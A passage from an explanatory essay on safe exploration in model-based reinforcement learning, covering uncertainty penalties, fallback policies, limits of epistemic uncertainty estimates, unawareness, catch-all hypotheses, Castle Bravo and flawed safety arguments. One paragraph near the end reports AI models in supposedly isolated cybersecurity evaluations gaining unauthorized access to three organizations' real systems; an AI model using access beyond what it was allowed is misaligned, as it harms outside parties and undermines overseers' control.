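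The cost estimate in step 2 is pessimistic, because it adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 3. For the proposed action, the model predicts a further cost of 2, and the uncertainty adds 3. The total is 8, so the agent takes the action. One step later, it has incurred 4 and the new estimate is 7, which makes 11, so the prior policy takes over. (The real algorithm also discounts later costs.)

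If the model is calibrated and λ is large enough, the estimate is never below the true expected cost. The agent can therefore always finish the episode within its budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode.

The prior policy's protection depends on the learned model. The assumption about the prior policy's cost covers episodes that it runs from the start, but SOOPER lets the new policy enter states that the prior policy would avoid, and may hand over control there. A cautious driver who is safe when he drives the whole way may be unable to prevent a crash if he takes the wheel at full speed two metres from an obstacle. The agent relies on its model to predict when the handover would come too late.

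### What the experiments measure

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across an ensemble's predictions as σ_n. They report that this gave reliable uncertainty estimates, and mention recalibration as a way to improve them. The proof still assumes known slope limits and a known bound on the RKHS norm of f, and the ensemble provides neither.

In five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. In one of these tasks, which involved a racing car, the simulator used for the prior policy left out the interaction between tyres and ground. The proof requires Gaussian noise added to the next state, but the average costs also stayed within the limits when Wendl and colleagues instead disturbed the actions by up to a quarter of their maximum size.

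They then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, its average cost stayed within the limit, and its final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. Even if each repetition was safe, five safe repetitions would still be compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

These experiments measure cost and reward, which matter most to a user, but they do not measure calibration. A low cost can mean that the true dynamics stayed inside the plausible set, that the prior policy was cautious enough to make up for a bad model, or that the task never led the agent to where the model was badly wrong. In the simulated tasks, researchers could tell these explanations apart by counting how often the true next state fell outside μ_n ± β_n σ_n, because a simulator can compute that state for any action, including those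 the agent proposed but did not take.

### Staying safe with the truth outside the set

Calibration is sufficient but not always necessary for safety. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* gives a weaker condition for systems without randomness. Its model lists the possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the listed states occurs.

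The condition uses a risk score for each state. The score is 0 if the agent can stay safe forever from that state, and otherwise γ^N, where γ is below 1 and N is the number of steps until an accident in the worst case. With γ = 0.9, an accident in two steps gives a score of 0.81 and one in ten steps gives 0.35. Safety survives a missed truth if, for every state and action,

highest risk among the listed next states ≥ risk of the true next state.

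(The paper's prose has this comparison the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

For an action in the feasible zone, every listed next state has a risk of 0, so the true next state must have a risk of 0 too. The agent then has another safe action, and the same argument applies to the next step. Suppose a model predicts that a command will move a small robot 10 to 20 cm forward on a table, but a snagged cable pulls it 5 cm back. Despite the wrong prediction, the robot is still safe if the model can identify a safe move from its new position, but it falls if the edge of the table was 3 cm behind it.

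An engineer can check the condition for actions the agent has already taken by seeing whether each led to a state inside the zone. A full check for untried actions requires the true dynamics. She may sometimes know the direction of the model's error but not its size. For example, a model that leaves out air resistance overestimates how far a car travels before it stops, which is a safe error when the only danger is a wall ahead. When there are several dangers, the same error can make the model overestimate one and underestimate another.

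The paper discusses this condition in a few sentences and does not test it. In all three of its experiments, the initial sets are centred on the true next states, so the model class contains the truth from the start. The experiments do show that pessimism can greatly reduce exploration. The algorithm uses a slope limit L to extend its knowledge beyond the explored zone. In a simple task with a true slope of 1.73, the agent explored the whole zone that would be feasible under the true model when L was 1.90, but only about 1% when L was 2.00.

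The paper recommends starting with a high L and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true slope. A user who doesn't know the true slope can't tell when to stop.

### From average calibration to the chosen plan

These proofs assume calibration at every state and action, but the evidence for it is usually an average over recorded transitions. Exploration changes the mix of transitions, because each new policy visits different states from the policies that produced the data, and SOOPER's bonus draws it towards uncertain ones. Suppose a model's intervals hold for 99.9% of familiar transitions and 80% of unfamiliar ones. They hold 99.7% of the time overall if 1% of the agent's transitions are unfamiliar, but only 90% of the time if half are.

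Planning makes this worse because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward rather than a random one. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. A safety check based on the model passes all 900 safe plans and 5 unsafe ones, so 99.4% of the passed plans are safe. But if one of those 5 has the highest predicted reward of the passed plans, the planner chooses it.

The planner picks an unsafe plan about 0.6% of the time if predicted reward is unrelated to safety, but 10% of the time if the five unsafe plans are scattered at random among the 50 plans with the highest predicted reward.

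Unsafe plans are likely to rank near the top, because fast routes often pass close to obstacles and because the same mistake can make a plan look both safer and more rewarding than it is. For example, a model that underestimates skidding predicts that a racing car can take a corner at high speed without hitting anything. The agent will correct the model after the crash, but if the other four unsafe plans rest on different mistakes, the planner may go on to try each of them.

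The plan with the highest prediction tends to be overrated even when the model has no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-ranked plan is then overrated by about 32 points on average. With ten plans, it would be overrated by about 15. A margin of 23 points covers the optimistic error of 99% of the plans, but it is almost always too small for the top-ranked one. In practice the effect is usually weaker, because plans differ in real quality and similar plans share errors.

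This selection effect doesn't invalidate the proofs. If the intervals hold for all states and actions at once, they also hold for those in the plan the planner chooses. A correct Bayesian posterior gives similar protection, because its expected reward for a plan already accounts for the chance that the prediction is too high. Users go wrong when they treat evidence that a model is calibrated on average as evidence that it is calibrated everywhere, because the planner searches for the cases where errors are hidden by the average.

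### Wrong models and the ranking of policies

Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for when an agent performs well in its model but worse in reality because it takes advantage of the model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when B is really better.

The main theorem applies to systems with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains some policy and all small changes to its action probabilities. If ranking these policies by predicted reward gives a different order from ranking them by real reward, and neither reward is the same for every policy, then in at least one pair the policy with the higher predicted reward has the lower real reward. In the proof, a small change to a policy that raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one gives such a pair immediately.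 If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two rankings are the same. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies, so discarding the bad policies does not avoid the problem.

The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. If the model and reality rank policies differently, they must already disagree about some pair. The theorem adds that they must put at least one pair in opposite orders, rather than differ only over ties. Those two policies may differ only slightly in value, both may be safe, and the planner may choose neither, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often a planner's choice is unsafe.

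A second result in the paper is more useful because it takes the size of the reversal into account. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event after a single step is off by at most m. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or roughly how many steps ahead matter to an agent with discount factor γ. If it is no longer than

H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/m ) ],

then the model never prefers one policy by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε. With ε = 1 and m = 0.01, H is 11 steps. With m = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so a model has to be a hundred times more accurate to allow planning about nine times as far ahead.

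### Short horizons

This result supports the common remedy of planning only a few steps ahead. Frauenknecht and colleagues give a bound with a similar pattern for exploitation, which they measure as the gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and in reality. Their bound is proportional to a sum that, without discounting, grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the sum by 78.

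Both results need a limit on the model's largest error. In the formula for H, m covers every state and action, including those nobody has tried. Frauenknecht and colleagues need the limit only inside the region where they trust the model, but they have to identify that region by ensemble disagreement, which misses errors that all the members share.

The tolerance ε can also be large enough to allow an accident. If an accident counts as −1,000 and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the user has to rescale the rewards before applying the formula. An ε of 1 then corresponds to 1,001 points on the original scale, which is more than the 1,000-point penalty for an accident.

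A short horizon also creates a danger, because a crash can become unavoidable before it falls within the horizon. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away and needs about 29 m to brake. A planner with a one-second horizon predicts that the car will travel 20 m without hitting anything, so it accepts the plan. By the end of that second, the wall is 10 m away and the car can't stop in time. Short-horizon planning therefore needs to restrict where a plan may end, for example to a feasible zone or to a state from which a fallback policy can recover.

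Frauenknecht and colleagues likewise warn that short horizons can lead to short-sighted decisions. Instead of using a fixed horizon, their method, Infoprop, tracks how much uncertainty builds up along a simulated run and stops the run when the total passes a limit. They report that a small unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and outperformed a conventional controller. This is good evidence that such models can be useful on real hardware, but it measures performance rather than safety.

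### Penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to penalize uncertain plans. Suppose the model predicts 100 points for plan A, which would really earn 40, and 80 for plan B, which would earn 78. The ensemble's disagreement is 25 for A and 5 for B. If the planner subtracts three times the disagreement, A scores 25 and B scores 65, so the planner correctly chooses B. But if all the ensemble members share the error about A and their disagreement is only 2, A scores 94 and wins. The penalty then increases A's lead from 20 points to 29, because the members disagree more about B.

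The proof for SOOPER requires a very large penalty. For costs between 0 and 1 and a kernel value of at most 1, the formula for λ is

λ = γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √k) · β/σ,

where k is the number of state variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With γ = 0.99, k = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. If the model's uncertainty were just 0.001 at every step, the discounted penalties would add up to 594, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. The prior policy would take over at once.

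Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting and test its effect on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. Higher values reliably kept the cost within the limit, while lower ones gave better performance. The test supports the penalty as a practical tool, at least on this task, but it does not show how large λ would need to be for a system whose errors the ensemble fails to detect.

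### Fallback policies and safety filters

Fallback policies have better experimental support, including SOOPER's results on the real car. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a related method, Dyna-SAuR, which trains a safety filter along with the agent. The filter replaces a proposed action with the closest one that avoids both failures and uncertain regions of the model. According to their summary, it reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the average cost. They state that the method gives no rigorous guarantee.

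They also describe UPSi, a filter that plans ahead before each action and computes which states the system could reach. They call this computation rigorous, but it too relies on valid estimates from an ensemble. The version they tested in training was simplified, and it substantially reduced failures.

A fallback policy can draw on knowledge from outside the learned model. An engineer can test a braking routine on a closed track, or base it on physics that she trusts, without relying on the ensemble's predictions. For SOOPER, she would need to test the prior policy from the states in which it has to take over, at the speeds and distances that the new policy reaches. If it can recover from all of them, an overoptimistic model does less damage. But these states change as the agent learns, so tests done before training may not cover later handovers.

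## Unknown unknowns and why epistemic uncertainty does not measure them

Penalties for uncertain plans, limits on simulated runs and most safety filters rely on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so they do nothing where the model is wrong but the estimate is low. Researchers usually get this estimate by splitting a prediction's uncertainty into an epistemic part and an aleatoric part, and neither part measures the possibilities that the model leaves out.

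### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives the possible outcomes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), the most widely used split is

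H[y | x] = E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x].

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction for input x, with each model θ weighted by its posterior probability (or equally, in an ensemble). The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is how much learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, so it measures their disagreement, which researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

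Suppose two equally weighted models predict the chance that an action is unsafe:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both of the first two rows. In the first row, the models agree that the chance is 50%, and in the second, each model is certain but they contradict each other. In the last row, the disagreement is zero, and it would be zero whether the real chance were 1% or 90%, because the real chance does not appear in the formula. An error that all the members of an ensemble share therefore adds nothing to the epistemic term.

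Mutual information has other weaknesses. The same paper lists among them that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If an engineer gives equal weight to every failure chance from 0 to 100%, the disagreement is 0.28 bits. If she is sure that the chance is either 0 or 100%, with equal odds, it is 1 bit. The paper prefers to split the variance,

Var[y | x] = E_θ[ p(1 − p) ] + Var_θ[ p ],

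where p is a model's probability for the outcome. In this example, the variance ranks the engineer's two states of mind in the same order (0.083 and 0.25), and the real chance is missing from this formula too.

### Disagreement shrinks while the error stays

Suppose a valve fails on 1% of warm days and 39% of cold days, and half of all days are cold. An engineer's log records the weather, but each model she considers assigns the same chance of failure to all days. As readings accumulate, her posterior settles at 20%. The disagreement among the models after n readings is about 0.72/n bits, which is about 0.07 bits after ten readings and 0.0007 bits after a thousand, but the forecast for any particular day is still 19 percentage points off.

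The effect of the weather is counted as aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that more data would not remove. A 20% chance has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and after a thousand readings almost all of it is counted this way. Using the weather record would reduce the average entropy to 0.52 bits, so more than a quarter of the apparent randomness comes from the engineer's choice of model class.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the same effect in regression neural networks that predict both a value and the variance of the noise around it. When the predicted value is systematically off, training pushes the estimated variance towards the real noise variance plus the square of the error. If a thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and the network's predictions are consistently off by 0.3 °C, the estimated standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32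 °C, which is about three times the true value.

In one experiment, a deep ensemble was trained on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, the ensemble missed part of the curve because the training method favours simple functions. Its noise estimate there was too high, while the disagreement between its members, which is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, stayed low.

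Disagreement among the members of a standard deep ensemble also misses part of the variation it is meant to measure. The members share one data set, so if the engineer had collected different readings, all the members would have changed together. To estimate this effect, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The variance among these networks was larger than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten.

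They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove, and to check separately for systematic error, using held-out data or expert knowledge. The first recommendation is sensible, but the bound does not always hold, since some of the Bayesian methods they tested gave higher estimates when data were scarce. Held-out data help only at inputs with recorded outcomes.

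### What "epistemic" should include

Hüllermeier and Waegeman counted doubt about the model class as epistemic, because it comes from lack of knowledge. Jiménez and colleagues, who include Waegeman, keep this broad definition and conclude that current estimation methods are "fundamentally incomplete". They list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- approximation error, when even the best function in the class is wrong;
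- estimation bias, when training systematically misses that function;
- data uncertainty, which comes from having one particular sample;
- procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training;
- distributional uncertainty, when new cases differ from the training data.

Disagreement covers at most part of the third and fourth. They expect approximation error to vanish for large neural networks, which can approximate practically any function, so they pay more attention to estimation bias. But a network can only approximate functions of the inputs it receives, so a large network does not help when an input such as the outdoor temperature is missing.

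*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes how far the conclusion of Jiménez and colleagues reaches. The paper concerns second-order models, such as ensembles and Bayesian posteriors, which give a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. It agrees that the spread of this distribution cannot encode bias, and proves this for models that meet a condition called epistemic calibration. But it argues that such models can still be trusted locally, even if no method can estimate all epistemic uncertainty. The two papers also define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues measure it from the true probability for each input, whereas the 2026 paper averages over cases with the same model prediction.

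*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) states a related condition. Across all the cases where the model predicts a given mixture of probabilities, the true probabilities must follow that mixture. The paper proves that the aleatoric estimate then matches the average randomness of those cases, and the epistemic estimate matches the variation in their true probabilities.

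The engineer's valve model fails this test, even though it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. It predicts a 20% chance of failure every day, and the valve fails on 20% of days. But predicting 20% with no disagreement implies that the chance is 20% on every individual day. If that were true and she ran two independent trials per day, both would fail on 4% of days. Both would actually fail on 7.6% of days, because failures cluster in cold weather. With one trial per day, she could detect the difference only by comparing the results with the weather record.

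The dispute is therefore partly about what "epistemic" means. If it refers only to uncertainty within the model class, a standard estimate can be correct and still give no warning that the class is wrong. An agent about to try an unfamiliar action needs a broader estimate that includes this possibility. Higher-order calibration brings the two estimates closer for cases that resemble past ones, where someone can repeat the trials, but an agent has no record of trials for an action it has never tried.

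### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Economists and decision theorists have long distinguished several ways of not knowing something. Here they are for a valve that might stick:

| State | What the engineer has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | One model with known probabilities | Records of thousands of identical valves show that 2% stick each winter |
| Uncertainty within a class | Several models and a probability for each | Half of the supplier's valves are of a type that sticks 1% of the time, and half are of a type that sticks 3% of the time |
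| Ambiguity | Several models or classes, but no basis for their probabilities | The valve is one of these two types, and nobody knows how common each is |
| Unawareness | A list that lacks the possibility | It has never occurred to her that a valve can stick |

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer with long records can calculate the chance of a house fire, and Knight called this risk. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no such records, and Knight called this uncertainty. Later economists often speak of ambiguity when people know the possibilities but not their probabilities. For example, an engineer may know that a valve is one of two types, one that sticks 1% of the time and one that sticks 3% of the time, but not how likely each type is. A Bayesian can still choose a prior. If she gives the two types equal weight, she gets a 2% chance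 of sticking, the same as if long records had shown that valves stick 2% of the time. An engineer who does not trust the equal weights might plan for the worse type and use 3%.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a theory for decision-makers who distrust their own model. Like robust planning, it uses a ball of models around a reference model. The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the ball excludes any model that allows outcomes the reference model rules out.

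The entropy split covers only the first two rows of the table. Its first term describes risk, and its second describes uncertainty within a class. It does not cover ambiguity, because the engineer has no agreed weights for averaging the models, or unawareness, because the missing model is not among those being averaged.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Theorists usually describe uncertainty with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. Probability theory also starts from such a list. An event is a set of states, and an agent knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that models of this type cannot represent any nontrivial form of unawareness.

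Unawareness here means failing to foresee a possibility. A doctor 50 years earlier was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, which is different from being unaware.

Other researchers had hoped to model unawareness using agents who fail to draw conclusions. In one example, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs. On a silent night, Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson concludes nothing. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it. This looks like unawareness, except that in the same model Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular, which makes no sense.

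Dekel and colleagues therefore require three things of an engineer who is unaware of sticking valves:

1. She does not know that the valve sticks, and she does not know that she does not know it.
2. She can never know that she is unaware of sticking valves in particular, although she may know that she is unaware of something.
3. She is also unaware of her own unawareness of sticking valves.

These requirements conflict with the standard assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state. By the third requirement, the engineer is unaware of her unawareness. So by the first, she does not know that she doesn't know about her unawareness. But by the second, in every state, she doesn't know about it. The standard assumption then implies that she knows she doesn't know about it, which is a contradiction.

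So nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Weaker assumptions do not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that under one of them, an agent who is unaware of one event must be unaware of every event and know nothing.

They trace the problem to using each state both as the theorist's complete description of a possible world and as a description the agent has in mind. An unaware agent's descriptions should be less complete than the theorist's. One solution is to add subjective states in which "the valve sticks" is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others, so that an agent can reason in a space with a poorer vocabulary. Their model allows several agents to be unaware of different things.

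Some researchers reject the conclusion about standard models. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish it. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends standard state spaces for two of them, while accepting that they may be inadequate for the third. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent does not know everything that is true in every state, so the model should not be refuted by assuming that the agent does. He proposes a revised version that allows unawareness.

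This dispute is about agents who reason about their own knowledge, which a heating controller does not do, and safe exploration does not require settling it. Whoever is right, an event outside the state space has no probability, so it adds nothing to the entropy. This differs from having a probability of zero, because if the controller's designer had considered sticking valves and set their probability to zero, a colleague could find the zero and question it.

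In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for an agent who discovers a new possibility. The rule adds the possibility and keeps the ratios between the old ones, whereas ordinary updating removes possibilities and rescales the rest. Suppose the woman who lost her keys thinks there is a 75% chance they are in the kitchen and a 25% chance they are in the car. She then remembers that she visited a neighbour. If she gives the neighbour's house 20%, the kitchen gets 60% and the car 20%, so the ratio between kitchen and car is still three to one.

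The rule does not determine the 20% for the neighbour's house, and keeping the ratio is not always reasonable. If she also remembers that she walked to the neighbour's house because the car was at the garage, the car becomes less likely relative to the kitchen. The rule also applies only after the discovery, and in safe exploration the discovery may come after the accident.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

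A Bayesian can object that she does not need a new theory, because she can give her listed models 95% of her probability and reserve 5% for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. This way she admits that her list may be incomplete without having to say what is missing.

The difficulty comes when she wants to update the 5%. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gave to the reading, and "something else" does not describe any particular world, so it does not have one. Suppose the listed models together gave today's reading a chance of 1%, and the engineer makes up a likelihood for the catch-all:

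| Likelihood she makes up | Probability of "something else" after the reading |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 72% |

The same reading can reduce the probability of the catch-all hypothesis to almost zero or make it the most probable hypothesis, depending on a number that does not come from the data.

She could use a vague model as a stand-in, such as one that gives every outcome the same probability. But this is another listed model, and it can lose its probability at the wrong time. Suppose the other listed models give each trial a 99% chance of being safe, and the vague model gives it 50%. After ten safe trials, the reserve has dropped from 5% to 0.006%. For the part that wears out and breaks on trial 200, the reserve would be practically gone long before then.

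A catch-all is still useful. The engineer can leave it at 5% and not update it on ordinary successes. This departs from Bayes' rule, but it is defensible when the successes come from familiar settings and the worry concerns unfamiliar ones. If the listed models predict a 0.1% chance of harm, the total chance is between 0.095% and 5.095%, depending on how dangerous "something else" is. She can't certify an action with a range this wide, but she also can't report 0.1% as the whole risk.

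She can also base the size of the reserve on past experience. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 400 repair reports for similar heaters contain 12 causes that appear only once, the next fault has about a 3% chance of having a new cause. Nobody needs to know what the new cause might be, but the next fault must come from the same population as the earlier ones. The estimate also does not indicate how much damage the new cause would do.

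The reserve can also affect decisions. If it adds the same risk to every action, it does not change their ranking. But if one action is reversible and the other could destroy the boiler, the engineer has a reason to prefer the reversible one, even if both are equally safe under the listed models. She only needs to judge how bad the worst result of each action could be, which is often easier than listing all its causes.

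### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device on Bikini Island in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Sources disagree about the predicted yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives roughly 5 to 6, and the website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a best guess of 6 within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was more than twice the best guess in every account and almost twice the top of the widest range.

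According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the test as an example of a wrong model within a well-understood theory. The designers knew the relevant nuclear physics, but their calculation left out the contribution of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. Nuclear Weapon Archive also attributes the unexpected yield to lithium-7.

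Disagreement between calculations would not have revealed the problem. Suppose five teams had calculated the yield from slightly different data, all ignoring the contribution of lithium-7. Their answers might have ranged from 4 to 8 megatons, and better measurements of everything else would have narrowed this range around the wrong value. If we treat the range as two standard deviations on either side of 6 megatons, a yield of 15 megatons is nine standard deviations above the prediction. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a yield at least that high is about 10⁻¹⁹. Probably no designer believed such a number, but it follows from treating the range as a complete description of the uncertainty.

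Castle Bravo is not a clear case of unawareness. The designers knew that the fuel contained lithium-7, so somebody could have asked what would happen if it contributed to the explosion. The omission was closer to an unquestioned probability of zero than to a possibility that nobody could have described. The case therefore does not support the view that unknown unknowns are always impossible to anticipate. It is also a warning against relying on expertise alone, because the designers were specialists who knew how much was at stake. Since the device used a new kind of fuel, accurate predictions for earlier devices would not have been strong evidence about this one.

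Reserving 5% for "something else" could have led the designers to plan for a yield well above their range, although it would not have given them reason to expect 15 megatons in particular. A safety factor of 2 on the upper estimate of 8 megatons would have covered the actual yield, but a factor of 1.5 would not. The designers had no way to calculate in advance which of the two factors to use.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

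Ord and colleagues offer a way to include such mistakes in a risk estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a risk really gives P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. The risk that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The flawed case then adds one in a million to the reader's probability of catastrophe, and the sound case adds about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, or about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%.

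The smaller the calculated risk, the more of the total risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to court cases about risky experiments and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's figure.

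One objection is that a flaw could also make the true risk lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate risks, but when the estimate is already one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

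They point out that this reasoning also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the report's.

Like the catch-all, "not A" is a label for everything that could be wrong with the argument. It does not come with a prediction, so the reader has to supply P(X | not A) from somewhere else. The formula makes this guess explicit and shows how much the total depends on it. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 10% chance of catastrophe if there is one, the total is one in 1,000. If those chances are instead one in 10,000 and one in a million, the total is about 1.1 in a billion, which is nearly a million times smaller and almost the same as in the report.

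### Where the numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by starting with records of past mistakes. A study of the medical literature found that journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, although staff have strong reasons to get the dose right. Ord and colleagues infer that it is not unreasonable to assume a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. Audits found errors in about 88% of the spreadsheets examined.

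These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Most spreadsheet errors probably don't change a decision, and a rounding mistake in a safety report may not matter either. A user of the formula needs the rate of flaws serious enough to invalidate the conclusion, which none of these records measures directly.

The number of steps in an argument is another starting point for estimating the chance that it contains an error. Before the RHIC particle accelerator began operating, physicists estimated the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

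The RHIC argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar collisions in nature. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected the argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

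Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the theory is inadequate, the model is inadequate or the calculation is wrong. If a reader gives the theory a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given that theory, and the calculation a 99.9% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing. Separating these failures helps reviewers decide where to look for errors. Rechecking the arithmetic for Castle Bravo would not have revealed the missing lithium-7 reaction, because the fault was in the model.

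Assumptions about the surroundings can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), tests that the company believed were cut off from the internet were connected to it, and its models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew of the connection before a review in July 2026, so a risk estimate that assumed isolation would have omitted this possibility.

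P(X | not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider, a later accelerator. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed and a catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They write that few people would claim to have much idea of its real value.

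A reasonable starting point for P(X | not A) is the risk that somebody would have assigned without the argument. In safe exploration, there is often some evidence about that risk. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model class is wrong, and δ is 0.01. In the test by Fiedler and colleagues with a misstated norm, about 13% of the runs on the worst function were unsafe. If she uses 13% for P(X | not A), the total chance of an unsafe run is about 1.6%. But that 13% comes from one kind of mistake and one artificial function. If instead 10% of untried settings on similar heaters are unsafe, and an agent with a wrong model tries 20 of them more or less at random, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is 88%, and the total rises to 5.3%. An agent that seeks out settings where a wrong model is too optimistic could do worse than random choice.

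Several independent arguments reduce the risk more than one very careful argument can. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. Its three arguments are that any black holes would decay, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would be plausible only if all three arguments failed.

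The engineer can do something similar with hardware by adding a cut-out that switches off the heater before it can do any damage. Suppose the cut-out fails one time in 100. If its failures are unrelated to errors in the model, a 5.3% chance of damage drops to about 0.05%. But if the cut-out and the learning agent use the same thermometer, a single faulty reading can make both fail.

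## Finding out that the model is wrong before harm is done

A cut-out limits the damage when the model is wrong, but it is better to discover the mistake earlier, from harmless readings. An agent's model predicts its readings, so a run of bad predictions is evidence against the model. Tests based on this can detect a problem within a few readings, but they only cover actions that the agent has already tried.

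### Contradictions and predictive checks

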